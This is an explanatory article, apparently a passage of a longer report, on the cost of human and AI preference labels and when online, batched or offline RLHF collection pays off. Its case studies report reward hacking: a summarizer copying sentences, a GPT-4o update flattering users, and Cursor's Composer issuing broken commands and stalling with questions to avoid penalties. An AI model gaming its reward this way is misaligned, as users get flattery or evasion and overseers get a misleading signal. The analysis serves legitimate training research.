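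The labels contributed little on some tasks. As a check, the team also trained policies on the same recordings with a reward of zero everywhere. On an object-pushing task, these policies scored 57.5, and OPRIDE with its ten labels scored 59.1. An offline algorithm that stays close to its data can do reasonably well without knowing the goal if the recordings already show suitable behavior. On sweeping, however, the zero-reward policies scored 29.0 and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

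For an idealized version of the algorithm, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the gap to the best policy. Leaving out logarithms and the length of the task, it is on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d}{K}}$$

where N is the number of recordings, C measures how well they cover the best policy, K is the number of questions, d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, and κ grows with the range of rewards. Better questions reduce only the second term. If none of the recordings shows a robot arm inserting the peg, C is very large, and no choice of questions about those recordings can make up for it.

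## What does a comparison cost, and can cheaper judges replace paid raters?

A human comparison can cost anywhere from a few cents to an hour of an expert's pay. Cutting the number of labels by four fifths saves a great deal at the top of that range but little at the bottom. Comparisons made while a model trains can also cost more, because raters have to answer quickly and expensive hardware may sit idle until they do.

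### How long a comparison takes

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of games and simulated robots. Each choice took three to five seconds, so each experiment needed only 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

Text takes longer because raters have to read it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how well AI models can imitate individual raters, timed 2,100 judgments on each of two datasets of conversations. People took just under a minute on average, not counting idle pauses, and about six minutes if they also explained their reasoning afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues gave raters a source document, a deliberately difficult question about it and two long answers. A choice took 419 seconds, about a hundred times as long as a choice between game clips.

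The time needed to compare professional work varies widely. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, specialists took over an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare legal documents written by an AI model. This was probably partly because each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three pairings, so they had already done much of the reading for the later comparisons. The lawyers may also have used shortcuts. The team estimated that about 66% of their above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length.

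The table below converts these times into prices at two hourly rates. The lower rate, $12, is about what *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid crowd workers to label TikTok comments. The higher rate, $125, is the one at which Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from a data company.

| What people compared | Time | At $12 an hour | At $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short clips | 4 seconds | $0.01 | $0.14 |
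| Answers in a conversation | 57 seconds | $0.19 | $1.98 |
| Two legal documents | 1.92 minutes | $0.38 | $4.00 |
| Two long answers about a document | 419 seconds | $1.40 | $14.55 |
| Finished professional work | 1 hour | $12 | $125 |

The most sought-after specialists cost more. Yang and colleagues valued the time of attorneys at large law firms at $1,000 an hour, so their median comparison was worth $32. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

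### From a judgment to a usable label

Few projects publish what they paid for preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect and clean comparisons for reward models, estimates that each human-annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Some of the annotators were the paper's authors, who worked without pay, so a commercial buyer would probably pay more. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost between $140,000 and $1 million. The true figure was probably higher, since Meta's raters also wrote the prompts.

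Buyers also pay for judgments they later throw away. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked crowd workers to decide whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. The workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but rejections raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Locally recruited students cost more per 100 examples, at $68.75, but less per 100 usable ones.

Preference datasets show similar waste. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 annotators, with up to five on each sample. Its vendor had people review every annotation at least twice, and the project excluded about half of all annotations. For its successor, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgments per sample from more than 6,400 people, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped samples on which even those three differed widely. The price of a usable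 comparison is therefore

$$c_{\text{usable}} = \frac{c \cdot k}{s}$$

where c is the price of one judgment, k the number of judgments per pair and s the share of pairs that survive the checks. At 50 cents a judgment, with four judgments per pair and 80% of pairs surviving, a usable comparison costs $2.50.

Commercial budgets are larger than research ones. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a small data contract. He expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and thinks developers probably "waste" millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. The lawyers' judgments in *JudgmentBench*, including their checklist scores, were worth about $48,500, although law firms donated part of the lawyers' time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the example of a $50,000 budget, which would buy 100,000 human-checked pairs at 50 cents each.

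The Skywork example leaves out time. The project had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that speed, 100,000 pairs would take 33 to 50 weeks, during which the model that wrote the answers would become more outdated. A developer can hire more raters, but Lambert reports that vendors book specialists in mathematics and programming weeks ahead, so the developer cannot always postpone a batch, even if it would be more useful later.

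### What collecting during training adds

The best public account of the extra burdens of online collection comes from Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a summary of that project, reports that labels usually arrived about 30 minutes after the model generated the answers.

Half an hour is a fast turnaround for human raters, but it would hold up a training run. If the system of Asghari and colleagues had waited 30 minutes for each of its 3,125 batches of 64 labels, the waits alone would have taken 65 days. If the run used 64 rented processors at $2 an hour each, every wait would cost $64, twice the price of the 64 labels at 50 cents each. The developer would also need 15 raters working at the same time to finish each batch in half an hour, because 64 comparisons at 419 seconds each take about seven and a half hours of work.

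Ziegler's team avoided most of the waiting by requesting labels early, so that raters always had at least 1,000 questions to answer. In a run with 60,000 labels and two million training answers, 1,000 labels correspond to about 33,000 answers, or nearly 2% of training. The judgments were slightly out of date when they arrived, which matters little if the policy changes slowly. Training still paused whenever the raters fell behind.

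Batched collection replaces these pauses with retraining after each round. Ziegler and colleagues expected that retraining the reward model would continue to take little compute, because human labels are expensive and datasets therefore stay small. Retraining the policy takes more compute as the model gets larger.

The online system was also harder to build. It ran data collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning together, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The team often had to switch to offline training to find and fix a bug, then switch back.

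One error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing only the reward would probably have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the policy wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the raters' standards. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text low ratings, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training, so they found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a training run.

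Quality control also suffered. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, mixed in test questions with known answers and removed people who did badly. It took the test questions from the starting model's answers. As training changed the policy, its answers became less like the starting model's, so a careless rater could in principle learn to recognize the test questions and take care only on those. By the time the company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after the run ended. With a fixed batch, a developer can remove a bad rater's labels before any model learns from them.

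The team had earlier asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. Those scores drifted during training as raters got used to the policy's new answers, which was one reason the team switched to comparisons.

### How OpenAI's raters came to reward copied sentences

The summarization policy in this project learned to copy whole sentences from its source. Its raters had instructions to penalize inaccurate summaries but none about copying. The starting model sometimes copied, and those summaries were usually accurate, so raters chose them and training made copying more common.

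Accuracy explains only part of the result. Raters also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a summary written by a person, by 97% to 3% on Reddit posts and 89% to 11% on news articles. They preferred those sentences to the trained policy's output too, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI concluded that raters wanted to work fast and could do so with a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it."

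Scale AI's checks were poorly suited to catching this. Its test questions were ones on which several trusted raters agreed, so the checks rewarded raters for agreeing with other raters, whether or not they shared the researchers' idea of a good summary. On Reddit summaries, two raters picked the same one of four options 46% of the time and two of the researchers did so 61% of the time, but a rater and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. The figures involving researchers have margins of error of about five points, so the gap between 46% and 38% is only suggestive.

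Ziegler and colleagues blamed the online setting for their failure to detect the copying. But the vague instructions would have caused trouble in any setting, and the team had collected its offline labels under the same time pressure. With a slower process, they could have read a first batch of labels and rewritten the instructions before buying the rest.

Copying did make the summaries more truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only statements that the source supported, compared with 6 of the starting model's summaries for each source.

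### What a fixed dataset allows

A developer with a fixed dataset can show people the same pairs again to check whether their choices are consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their choices after three days without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Raters were less consistent when they had called a response only slightly better, so the paper tested its models only on pairs where one response had seemed much better. A system that trains on each label within half an hour can't run this check before training.

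The answers in a fixed dataset can also be reused. Nvidia published *HelpSteer2* with separate ratings for each answer, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) later added direct comparisons of the same answers. Wang and colleagues collected their 40,476 samples on prompts and answers from an earlier feedback dataset, and released the result under a license that permits commercial use. Many buyers can't publish the data they commission because, as Lambert notes, the default contract terms often prohibit it.

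Preference data can be reused only to a limited extent because the answers come from particular models. Wang and colleagues used answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. They consider older collections, such as Anthropic's from 2022, low in quality today, partly because weaker models wrote the answers and partly because the prompts were simple.

To measure how useful existing datasets still are, the Skywork team trained the same reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets and averaged the scores on seven tests. Models trained on Nvidia's three generations of data scored 61.7, 63.6 and 68.2, in order of release. The later datasets were also larger and more carefully checked, so age explains only some of the rise. Training on all the datasets together gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset (69.4). In another experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs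 to a small checked set brought almost no gain.

These tests probably understate how much the age of preference data matters to a particular developer. They measure how well a reward model judges other people's benchmark answers, but a developer needs one that judges its own model's answers well. Lambert writes that data from the current family of models is especially important for this reason.

### AI judges

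A language model can compare two answers in seconds, which removes the wait for human raters. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, ran DPO and similar methods on fresh data this way. At each step the policy writes two answers to a prompt, a second language model, instructed on what makes a good answer, picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice. In human evaluations on several tasks, these policies beat both offline training and RLHF with a fixed reward model. Developers can also change what the judge rewards by rewriting its instructions, without collecting anything new.

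This method samples on-policy and uses a better judge, but it collects no new human judgments. A general language model is trained on much more varied text than a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers, so it may judge more reliably when the policy's style changes. However, its preferences stay fixed, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

AI judges usually cost less than human raters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 labeled comments for 0.1 cents each, while people cost 8.3 cents per comment. But the price depends on the model and the amount of text it reads and writes. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) each, and 0.25 cents for a model run on the researchers' own hardware. Three crowd workers cost £0.41 per example in total, or about 18 cents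 per person, so the most expensive AI judge cost twice as much as one human rater. Both studies collected simple labels, and comparing long answers would cost more with either people or AI judges.

The harder question is whether the choices are good enough. In *GDPval*, an automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, and experts agreed with one another on 71%. A simple model shows what the five points mean. Assume that every pair has a better answer, that an expert picks it with probability p, that the grader picks it with probability q, and that their errors are random and independent. Then

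$$(2p - 1)^2 = 2(0.71) - 1, \qquad (2p - 1)(2q - 1) = 2(0.66) - 1$$

which gives p = 0.82 and q = 0.75. The number of labels needed to detect a given difference in quality grows with 1/(2q − 1)², so the grader would need about 1.7 times as many labels as the experts. Since an expert comparison takes over an hour, the grader would be far cheaper.

The conclusion depends on the errors being random. If the judge consistently favors long answers, more labels only strengthen the reward model's bias toward length, and reinforcement learning will then produce longer answers. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 favors its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, and any dataset it labels will have the same bias. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though these companies had the strongest models.

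Recent models don't agree closely with lawyers. Yang and colleagues had each AI judge rank documents of three quality levels on 30 tasks, using the same comparisons as the lawyers. The average rank correlation with the lawyers' order, where 1 means identical order, was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model's lead may be chance, because with only three levels to rank, one reversed pair changes a task's correlation a lot.

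A judge can also be useful for comparisons even if its marks are inaccurate. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared AI marks for 56 student projects with those of teaching assistants, on a 100-point scale. On average, GPT-6 Sol's marks were 48.1 points below the assistants' marks, Opus 5.5's were 41.2 points below, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were only 10.2 points below. Yet Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, because it was harsh on nearly everyone, and constant harshness cancels out in a comparison. The AI graders had no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain some of the disagreement.

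People's inconsistency limits how often any judge can agree with them. Under the same simple model, raters who repeat their choice 68% of the time express their settled preference in 80% of comparisons. A judge that knew those preferences perfectly would therefore match only 80% of their choices.

### Mixing people and models

Many projects ask people about a few pairs and let a model label the rest. The Skywork team tested several versions of this on pairs that people had already labeled:

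| Who labels the pair | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar pairs that people had labeled | 93% | 84% |

In the last version, the AI model saw up to eight human-labeled examples resembling the new pair. These figures somewhat overstate the mixtures' performance, because the annotators who produced the original labels could use AI tools and web search themselves. A more informative comparison is between AI models alone and people without tools, who differ by only 6 points on objective questions and 13 on subjective ones. The team also found that models were faster and more reliable than non-experts on mathematics and programming. Human labels seem most valuable where answers differ in tone, taste or judgment.

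Its budget example, which relies on this division of labor, proposes spending $25,000 on 50,000 human-labeled pairs and another $25,000 on both 500,000 AI-labeled pairs at 5 cents each and several million automatically filtered pairs. The AI labels alone would use up the second $25,000, so the plan needs more money or fewer pairs.

*RLTHF* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) chooses more carefully which pairs people see. An AI model first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores then shows which pairs the AI model probably got wrong. People correct those pairs, and the process repeats. On Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summarization data, the method matched training on full human labels with only 6% to 7% of the human work. At Skywork's assumed prices, labeling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $8,000 instead of $50,000.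 The method can find only the AI errors that give a pair an unusual score. If the AI model favors long answers everywhere, the reward model will learn that preference too, and the mislabeled pairs won't have unusual scores.

A developer can test whether an AI judge is good enough before relying on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers the common case in which one expert has labeled some examples and someone else has to label the rest. The AI model and a non-expert both label the expert's examples, and the test measures which matches the expert more closely. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement because the alternative to the AI model is often a less qualified person.

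Developers can also ask raters for more than a choice between two answers. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, raters marked the passages they liked or disliked in both answers and gave reasons, which raised the time per pair by only 9%, to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new training pair in which the revised version counted as better, so one annotation yielded about ten pairs instead of one. When four people judged the trained models, the model trained on rewrites scored 1,634 Elo points and the model trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1,465, which means the first would win about 73% of the time. The evaluation covered only 40 prompts, and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The benefit also depends on the rewriting model, since no person checked that each rewrite was an improvement.

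### Users as raters

Chatbot users continually judge the current model's answers, at almost no cost to the developer. Some products show two answers and ask which is better, while others have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies value such judgments highly. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of offering paid comparison tests to businesses.

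Unlike paid raters, users choose when to respond, follow no guidelines, and may like an answer because it is pleasant. The Skywork tests suggest how this affects a reward model. Models trained on the two datasets of Arena votes best predicted human preferences on a test that also consists of Arena votes, scoring 69.4 and 67.1. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore style, they scored 58.4 and 55.6, among the lowest scores for any dataset. Votes teach a model to predict other voters' choices well, which is only part of what a developer wants.

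OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

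OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial was a weak safeguard because, like Ziegler's final evaluation, it relied on the same kind of judge as the training. We can't tell from this case how much of the harm came from the ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

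A narrower product has used live feedback with better results. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on whether users accept its suggestions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes one and a half to two hours. It illustrates the reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

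$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent unless users would accept at least a quarter of the time. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted 28% more of those it made, in relative terms.

Acceptance is a more demanding signal than a thumbs-up because the user has to live with the code afterwards. It also covers everyone who sees a suggestion, since nobody has to be asked for feedback. Training on acceptance can still reward code that looks right and fails later, and Cursor's figures measure the same acceptance that the training rewarded. Cursor reported these figures itself and did not publish a comparison with a model trained offline on the same feedback.

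## When is each way of collecting worth its cost?

Online collection may save labels, and it always adds other costs. Whether it pays depends on the price of a label and on how many labels it replaces. Suppose a developer wants a policy of a certain quality. Offline collection needs N₁ labels at price p to reach it, and online collection needs N₂. Online collection also has a surcharge m per label for quick turnaround and an extra fixed cost E for engineering, retraining and delay. The two bills are

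$$\text{offline} = N_1\,p, \qquad \text{online} = N_2\,(p + m) + E$$

and online collection is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{E + m N_2}{N_1 - N_2}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even price of a label. The inputs below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### A worked example

Suppose E is $500,000, made up of $300,000 for two engineers who each cost $300,000 a year and work on the system for six months, $100,000 for extra retraining and $100,000 for a later launch. If m is zero and the number of labels falls from 200,000 to 20,000, as in the simulated experiment of Asghari and colleagues, the break-even price is $2.78 per label. If the number of labels only halves, it is $5.

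The value of the same tenfold saving depends on the price of a label. At $50 for an expert's label, it is worth $9 million, or 18 times the fixed cost. At one cent for an AI label, it is worth $1,800, which would pay for less than one working day of the two engineers' time. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs around $1 or more in 2026, with some above $10, and that AI feedback costs less than a cent. Ordinary human labels therefore cost about as much as the break-even price, so whether the saving covers the fixed cost depends on the details of the project.

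A developer can often decide by comparing E with the total cost of offline collection. At $1 each, 200,000 offline labels cost $200,000, so online collection could not recover an E of $500,000 even if it needed no labels.

### Paying for computation instead of labels

Before paying raters to work during training, a developer can try on-policy sampling with a frozen reward model, which takes computation but no new labels. The offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues already does this, so their tenfold saving is in addition to any gain from on-policy sampling.

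For a chatbot, computation is usually cheap compared with labels. If generating and scoring a short answer costs a tenth of a cent, two million answers cost $2,000, as much as 2,000 labels at $1 each. The blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* suggests that the same may be true for the largest models, but it counts only the marginal cost of computing for final training runs, not data centers or earlier research.

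The answer changes when each attempt is long. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents that research a question over many steps, and it uses DPO on fixed data to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. The starting model made several attempts at each task, and an AI judge scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four comparisons per task and about 21,000 in total. If one such attempt cost 50 cents, two million attempts would cost $1 million.

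### How much does the label saving matter?

The table below lists the break-even price for each saving, with E at $500,000 and 200,000 offline labels. The last column uses the earlier example of idle processors, which cost $64 per batch of 64 labels.

| Reduction in labels | Online labels | Break-even price, no surcharge | Break-even price, $1 surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 160,000 | $12.50 | $16.50 |
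| 2 times | 100,000 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 5 times | 40,000 | $3.13 | $3.38 |
| 10 times | 20,000 | $2.78 | $2.89 |
| 1,000 times | 200 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Once the number of labels needed for a fixed quality target has fallen about fivefold, a further reduction hardly lowers the break-even price, because most of the labels have already been saved. The dispute over whether the gain is tenfold or a thousandfold therefore matters much less here than whether the gain would be even twofold with real raters.

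In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. Active selection beat random selection for all five when a program supplied the choices and always preferred the recording with the higher true score. When crowd workers made the choices, it did so for none of them, and all five predicted the choices poorly. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. They designed their method for a single rater.

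Even with the simulated rater, the gains depended on choosing the question expected to reveal most about the reward model. When Zhou and Biyik instead chose questions by disagreement, the principle that Asghari's team used, the two best methods did no better than with random questions. These experiments tested only the choice of questions, on fixed recordings, so they aren't evidence against the other source of savings, collecting judgments of a newer model's answers. The best evidence for those savings is the equal-budget test at Anthropic.

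A developer who doubts the tenfold saving can assign it a probability q. If online collection otherwise saves nothing, the break-even price is $2.78/q per label. To break even, q must be at least 5.6% if labels cost $50 each and at least 56% if they cost $5.

### How good does the policy have to be?

A higher quality target needs more labels under any schedule, and in the DeepMind experiment the advantage of online collection grew with the number of labels. The two gains that Asghari and colleagues report, tenfold at 20,000 online labels and a projected thousandfold at a million, imply these figures for other targets if their fitted curves hold:

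| Online labels | Offline labels for the same quality | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9,800 | $105 |
| 10,000 | 44,000 | $15 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | $2.78 |
| 50,000 | 1.5 million | $0.35 |

Only the third row is based on a measured result, and the last row goes far beyond the longest offline run. Still, the table's direction seems right, in that a developer satisfied with a modest improvement has little reason to build an online system.

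On some tasks, more labels also eventually add little, whenever they are collected. In a simulated sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues found that 20,000 to 60,000 choices trained a small policy nearly as well as direct access to the true score.

If offline collection can't reach the target with any amount of data, N₁ is infinite, the break-even price is zero, and the formula no longer helps. The developer then has to decide whether the extra quality is worth the full cost of online collection. For example, Christiano's agent that never tried to score in Pong might not have improved with ten times as many clips of a beginner.

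### How many rounds?

Batched collection saves less but uses a simpler system. Theory for dueling bandits, which choose pairs from a fixed list of options, suggests a few rounds capture much of the benefit. In *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022), the bound on regret after T comparisons in B rounds contains the factor T^(1/B). For 200,000 comparisons, that factor is 447 with two rounds, 58 with three and about 11 with five. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) proves that about log T rounds, here 12, are enough to match the best fully sequential algorithms as T grows. A language model's options change as it trains, so these results are only a guide.

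Evidence from reward models is weaker. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) varied how many labels raters supplied at a time and found that small batches were generally more stable, though most of its selection methods showed no clear trend. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls feedback at every round impractical and uses "lazy updates" to reduce the raters' workload.

To add rounds to the cost model, suppose that each round after the first costs $50,000 for retraining and waiting, and that R rounds need 20,000 + 180,000/R labels. One round is then the offline case, and many rounds approach the online one. The cheapest number of rounds is about

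$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{180{,}000\,p}{50{,}000}}$$

so it grows with the square root of the label price. With whole numbers of rounds, the bills are:

| Price of a label | Offline | Batched, best number of rounds | Fully online |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $200,000 | $160,000 (2 rounds) | $520,000 |
| $5 | $1 million | $475,000 (4 rounds) | $600,000 |
| $50 | $10 million | $2.3 million (13 rounds) | $1.5 million |

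On these assumptions, offline collection is cheapest when a label costs less than about $0.56, batched collection is cheapest from there to about $8, and fully online collection is cheapest above that. A different curve would move these boundaries, but the middle range is wide enough to explain why Ziegler's team planned to switch to batches after its online experiments. Batches also make active selection easier, as the team noted, because standard methods for choosing a whole batch of questions apply directly.

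### Will anyone use the data again?

A developer can spread the cost of an offline dataset over several projects. If the 200,000 labels serve two projects equally well, each pays for 100,000, and the break-even price rises from $2.78 to $6.25. With five projects, it is $25. With ten, each project pays for 20,000 labels, as many as online collection needs, so online collection costs more at any label price. This assumes that old comparisons stay useful for new models, which becomes less likely as the models change.

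Projects can also reuse software. If five projects share the $300,000 of engineering and each pays the other $200,000 itself, the fixed cost per project falls to $260,000 and the break-even price to $1.44. Online collection is therefore easier to justify for a company that trains a new model every few months than for a single project.

### Which regime suits which project?

In four common cases, the label price largely determines which way of collecting is worth its cost. Throughout the table, E is $500,000 and m is zero. The label counts are rough guesses, except for the 5,000 for the style task, which Ziegler and colleagues tested, and the 1.4 million for the assistant, which Meta collected for Llama 2.

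| Case | Offline labels | Online labels | Break-even price | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple style task | 5,000 | 2,500 | $200 | About $1 |
| General assistant | 1.4 million | 700,000 | $0.71 | $1 or more |
| Scarce experts | 2,000 | 200 | $278 | $50 |
| Small team with AI labels | 200,000 | 20,000 | $2.78 | Under $0.01 |

Fixed labels with on-policy sampling are the best fit for **a simple style task**. Online collection brought no clear gain in Ziegler's style tasks, and quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000 labels. The labels cost a few thousand dollars in total. This is the safest of the six recommendations, although the experiment used a small model from 2019 and a policy that stayed close to its starting point.

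**A general assistant that a company improves over months** suits batched collection. The company will retrain the model repeatedly anyway, so each round adds less cost, and it needs enough labels for a twofold saving to matter. The size of that saving is a guess, because the Anthropic test shows that newer answers improve quality at an equal budget but not how many older labels would have had the same effect. Lambert reports that companies regard human preference data as a major technical advantage, which suggests they find it worth buying but doesn't show which schedule they use.

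Collecting in batches also takes preparation. Lambert warns that comparisons tend to become outdated if a team can't use them for training right away, and that a first-time team may spend the last weeks of a contract collecting comparisons of models it has little confidence in. Such a team should probably set up its training and evaluation with public data first.

**Scarce expert raters** may supply too few labels to justify online collection, even though each label is expensive. If specialists can supply only 2,000 labels for a total of $100,000, saving 90% of that doesn't cover a $500,000 system. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that medical comparisons may need expert knowledge and careful judgment, which makes them hard to scale up and can also lower their quality. Requiring an answer within half an hour would make both problems worse.

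A few batches with active query selection fit better. If the selection software costs $30,000 and halves the number of labels, it saves $50,000. The developer could also send experts only the prompts on which an ensemble disagrees, as Singhal and colleagues do. If money isn't the limit, the developer can keep all 2,000 labels and use better questions to get a better policy. Expert time is probably worth planning carefully, but it is much less certain that an algorithm will choose better questions than the experts would. A few specialists who share standards should at least be closer than a crowd to the single rater for whom Zhou and Biyik designed their method.

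**A small team with public data** should start with fixed labels and on-policy sampling, because its first labels are free. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also recommends offline collection when raters aren't readily available to give feedback in real time. If the team needs fresh judgments, Lambert advises trying AI feedback first and expects growing projects to add human feedback later. An AI judge removes most of E and lets the team label the current policy's answers throughout training.

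Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but more bias, which buying more labels can't remove. A small team that uses AI preferences can therefore be confident about the cost but less sure about the judgments, and it should spend some of what it saves on having people read the results.

**A product with live users** doesn't fit the formula, because users' reactions cost almost nothing and the developer can't get them any other way. The developer pays for the system that turns reactions into training data and for people to watch for unwanted changes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In tests that split users between versions, the agent's edits stayed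 in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Gains this small take a lot of traffic to detect. If 80% of edits survived before and the rise is relative, a two-standard-error test needs about 3,800 edits in each group. Jackson and colleagues also say the training signal is noisy and needs large batches, and that the fast cycle keeps the data close to on-policy. A product with a few hundred users a day would do better to collect reactions for weeks and train on them in a batch.

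Cursor also had to fix its reward twice. At first the system discarded attempts that contained invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team caught the second problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. Online training is a reasonable choice for a large product with a measurable outcome, such as whether users keep the code. Training on users' ratings of answers is riskier, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. No published test compares either kind of online training with offline training on the same feedback.

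**Slow robot trials** reverse the usual costs, because the robot needs minutes to produce two clips that a person can compare in seconds. Suppose a pair of trials takes two minutes of robot and operator time at $60 an hour. Each online label then costs an extra $2, while recorded trials add no cost. With the tenfold saving, the break-even price is $3, and a comparison of clips costs a few cents. Offline collection is clearly the better choice, preferably with active selection among the recordings, as in the OPRIDE experiments.

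Computing requirements support the same conclusion. *OGPO* (2026), which trains robot control models without preference labels, reports about 68 hours on four consumer graphics cards for four sets of tasks. An online method took about 175 hours on eight data-center processors for one set. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs, and it leaves out the risk of damage when a half-trained policy moves a real robot arm.

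This recommendation depends on what the recordings contain. Zhou and Biyik took recordings from five real robot arms and labeled each success as better than a failure, but they could use only three tasks because many of the others had too few recordings or far more failures than successes. If the robot has never succeeded, it has to make new trials. A few rounds of trials, each followed by a batch of comparisons, would cost less than keeping raters on call while the robot moves.
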